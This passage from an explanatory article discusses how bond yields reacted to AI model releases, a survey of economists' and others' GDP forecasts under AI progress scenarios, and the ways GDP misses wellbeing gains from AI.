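Taken literally, the first of these readings is hard to believe. If the effects of all 30 releases were separate and permanent, they would have reduced expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the normal 2 percent. Andrews and Farboodi followed yields for only about six weeks, and some releases came close together, so the effects may not add up in this way. Other explanations allow yields to fall even when investors expect faster growth:

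- AI's gains may go mainly to people who own shares. Those who hold safe bonds would then expect to be poorer, and would save more.
- Wealthy people save a large part of their income, so if they receive most of the gains, they may buy more bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more taxes and make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, with the writer of *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, make this argument.
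- AI may make the future more uncertain, so people save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi's simple model finds little sign of this.

The investment firm PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI could lower interest rates for several years even while it raises long-run growth.

The pattern of falling yields seems fairly robust. An earlier version of the study, covering 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, also found it, according to MIT Sloan. Andrews and Farboodi checked that no three releases were responsible for the result, and compared the release dates with other events that move bond markets. Björkegren found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. That difference is hard to explain if better AI simply means more growth.

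The bond data show that investors take AI seriously enough to trade on it in one of the world's largest markets, but not whether they expect explosive growth. Technology companies seem more optimistic. Wachter and Wachter, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, infer from these companies' spending that they expect high GDP growth, although with great uncertainty.

### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

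Three scenarios describe what AI could do by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The growth figures are economists' median forecasts of average annual GDP growth from 2025 to 2029.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6 percent | 2.0 percent |
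| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take five days, and driving anywhere people can | 47.4 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0 percent | 3.3 percent |

The second table combines the company employees and policy researchers as AI experts. It compares each group's overall forecast with its forecast for the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
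|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

Even the overall forecasts are fairly optimistic compared with official ones. Most government and private growth forecasts for the late 2020s are close to 2 percent, and those for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

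The forecasts for the rapid scenario are much more surprising. In it, machines are better than people at most work by 2030, yet economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent almost 20 years later. Korinek and Suh's example of full automation gave 18 percent. In the written explanations that Karger and colleagues summarised, economists mentioned ageing populations, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent.

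These are reasonable grounds for expecting a delay, but less convincing grounds for expecting slow growth in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data shown next to each question. Economists were also quite uncertain, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario.

The results may also depend on who answered. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished a survey that took about eight hours. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference, but this can't correct for any other ways in which people who volunteer for such a survey differ from those who don't.

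The survey's AI forecasts are already somewhat dated, because scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so much since the survey began. Economists would probably now give the slow scenario less than a 38.6 percent chance. Their growth forecasts might not change much, though, because a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely but had similar economic expectations.

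### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's uncertainty about their own answer. Another 16 percent came from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario. Only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

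Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI was therefore roughly 50 times as important as disagreement about AI progress. Some of the disagreement about economic effects may be about technology, since two people can read the same scenario and imagine different robots. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios similarly.

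The result also depends on which economists were surveyed. Most of them expect similar growth in every scenario, so their forecasts depend little on which one occurs. If growth is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one, moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by only 0.26 points. If growth in the rapid scenario were 20 percent, the same change would raise expected growth by 3.6 points. The speed of AI progress therefore matters much more to the forecasts of people who think rapid progress would bring explosive growth, so Cunningham's claim could still be right for the wider debate between economists and AI developers.

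### What GDP leaves out

Faster growth may also not bring better lives. In the rapid scenario, economists expect GDP in 2050 to be 25 percent higher than in their overall forecast, but the median household's income to be only about 7 percent higher, at $100,000 instead of $93,175. They expect average life satisfaction to be slightly lower, at 6.5 instead of 6.7 on a ten-point scale.

GDP can also miss improvements because it values goods at their market price. Suppose 100 million people would each pay $200 a year for an AI tutor but get it for free. They are better off by $20 billion a year, while GDP may include little more than the cost of running the computers. If some of them stop paying human tutors, measured output may fall.

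Statisticians try to correct for falling prices. If spending on software rises 5 percent while its price drops 5 percent, they record growth of about 10.5 percent in the quantity of software. If they overlook the price change, they record only 5 percent. The correction is hard to get right when products change quickly. The recent upward revision of estimated GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent came largely from new figures for software prices, according to The Rio Times. The correction is harder still for completely new products, which have no earlier price for comparison.

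Some small contributions to GDP are accurate rather than measurement errors. When something becomes nearly free, people use it until one more unit is worth almost nothing to them. Further improvements then add little to GDP, and often little to people's lives. GDP's larger omission is the benefit of having the product at all.

Jones and Trammell propose tracking wellbeing through the value people put on their own lives. Economists can estimate this from choices about risk. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in return for $1,000, they value a life at about $10 million. In the standard theory,

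value of a year of life = wellbeing from that year / wellbeing from one more dollar

Suppose free medical advice, tutoring and entertainment made each year of life 20 percent better, while incomes and the usefulness of an extra dollar stayed the same. The value of a year of life might rise from $250,000 to $300,000 with no change in GDP. This approach would include benefits that have no price, without requiring anyone to list them.

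The value people place on life can rise faster than their wellbeing, because an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. For example, someone might consume $50,000 a year and value a year of life at $250,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, doubling their consumption raises their wellbeing by 14 percent but raises the value they place on a year of life to about $569,000. Economists would therefore have to estimate how much an extra dollar adds to wellbeing before using the measure. Estimates of the value of life also vary widely between studies, so the method is better suited to comparing decades than to detecting AI's effect over the past year.
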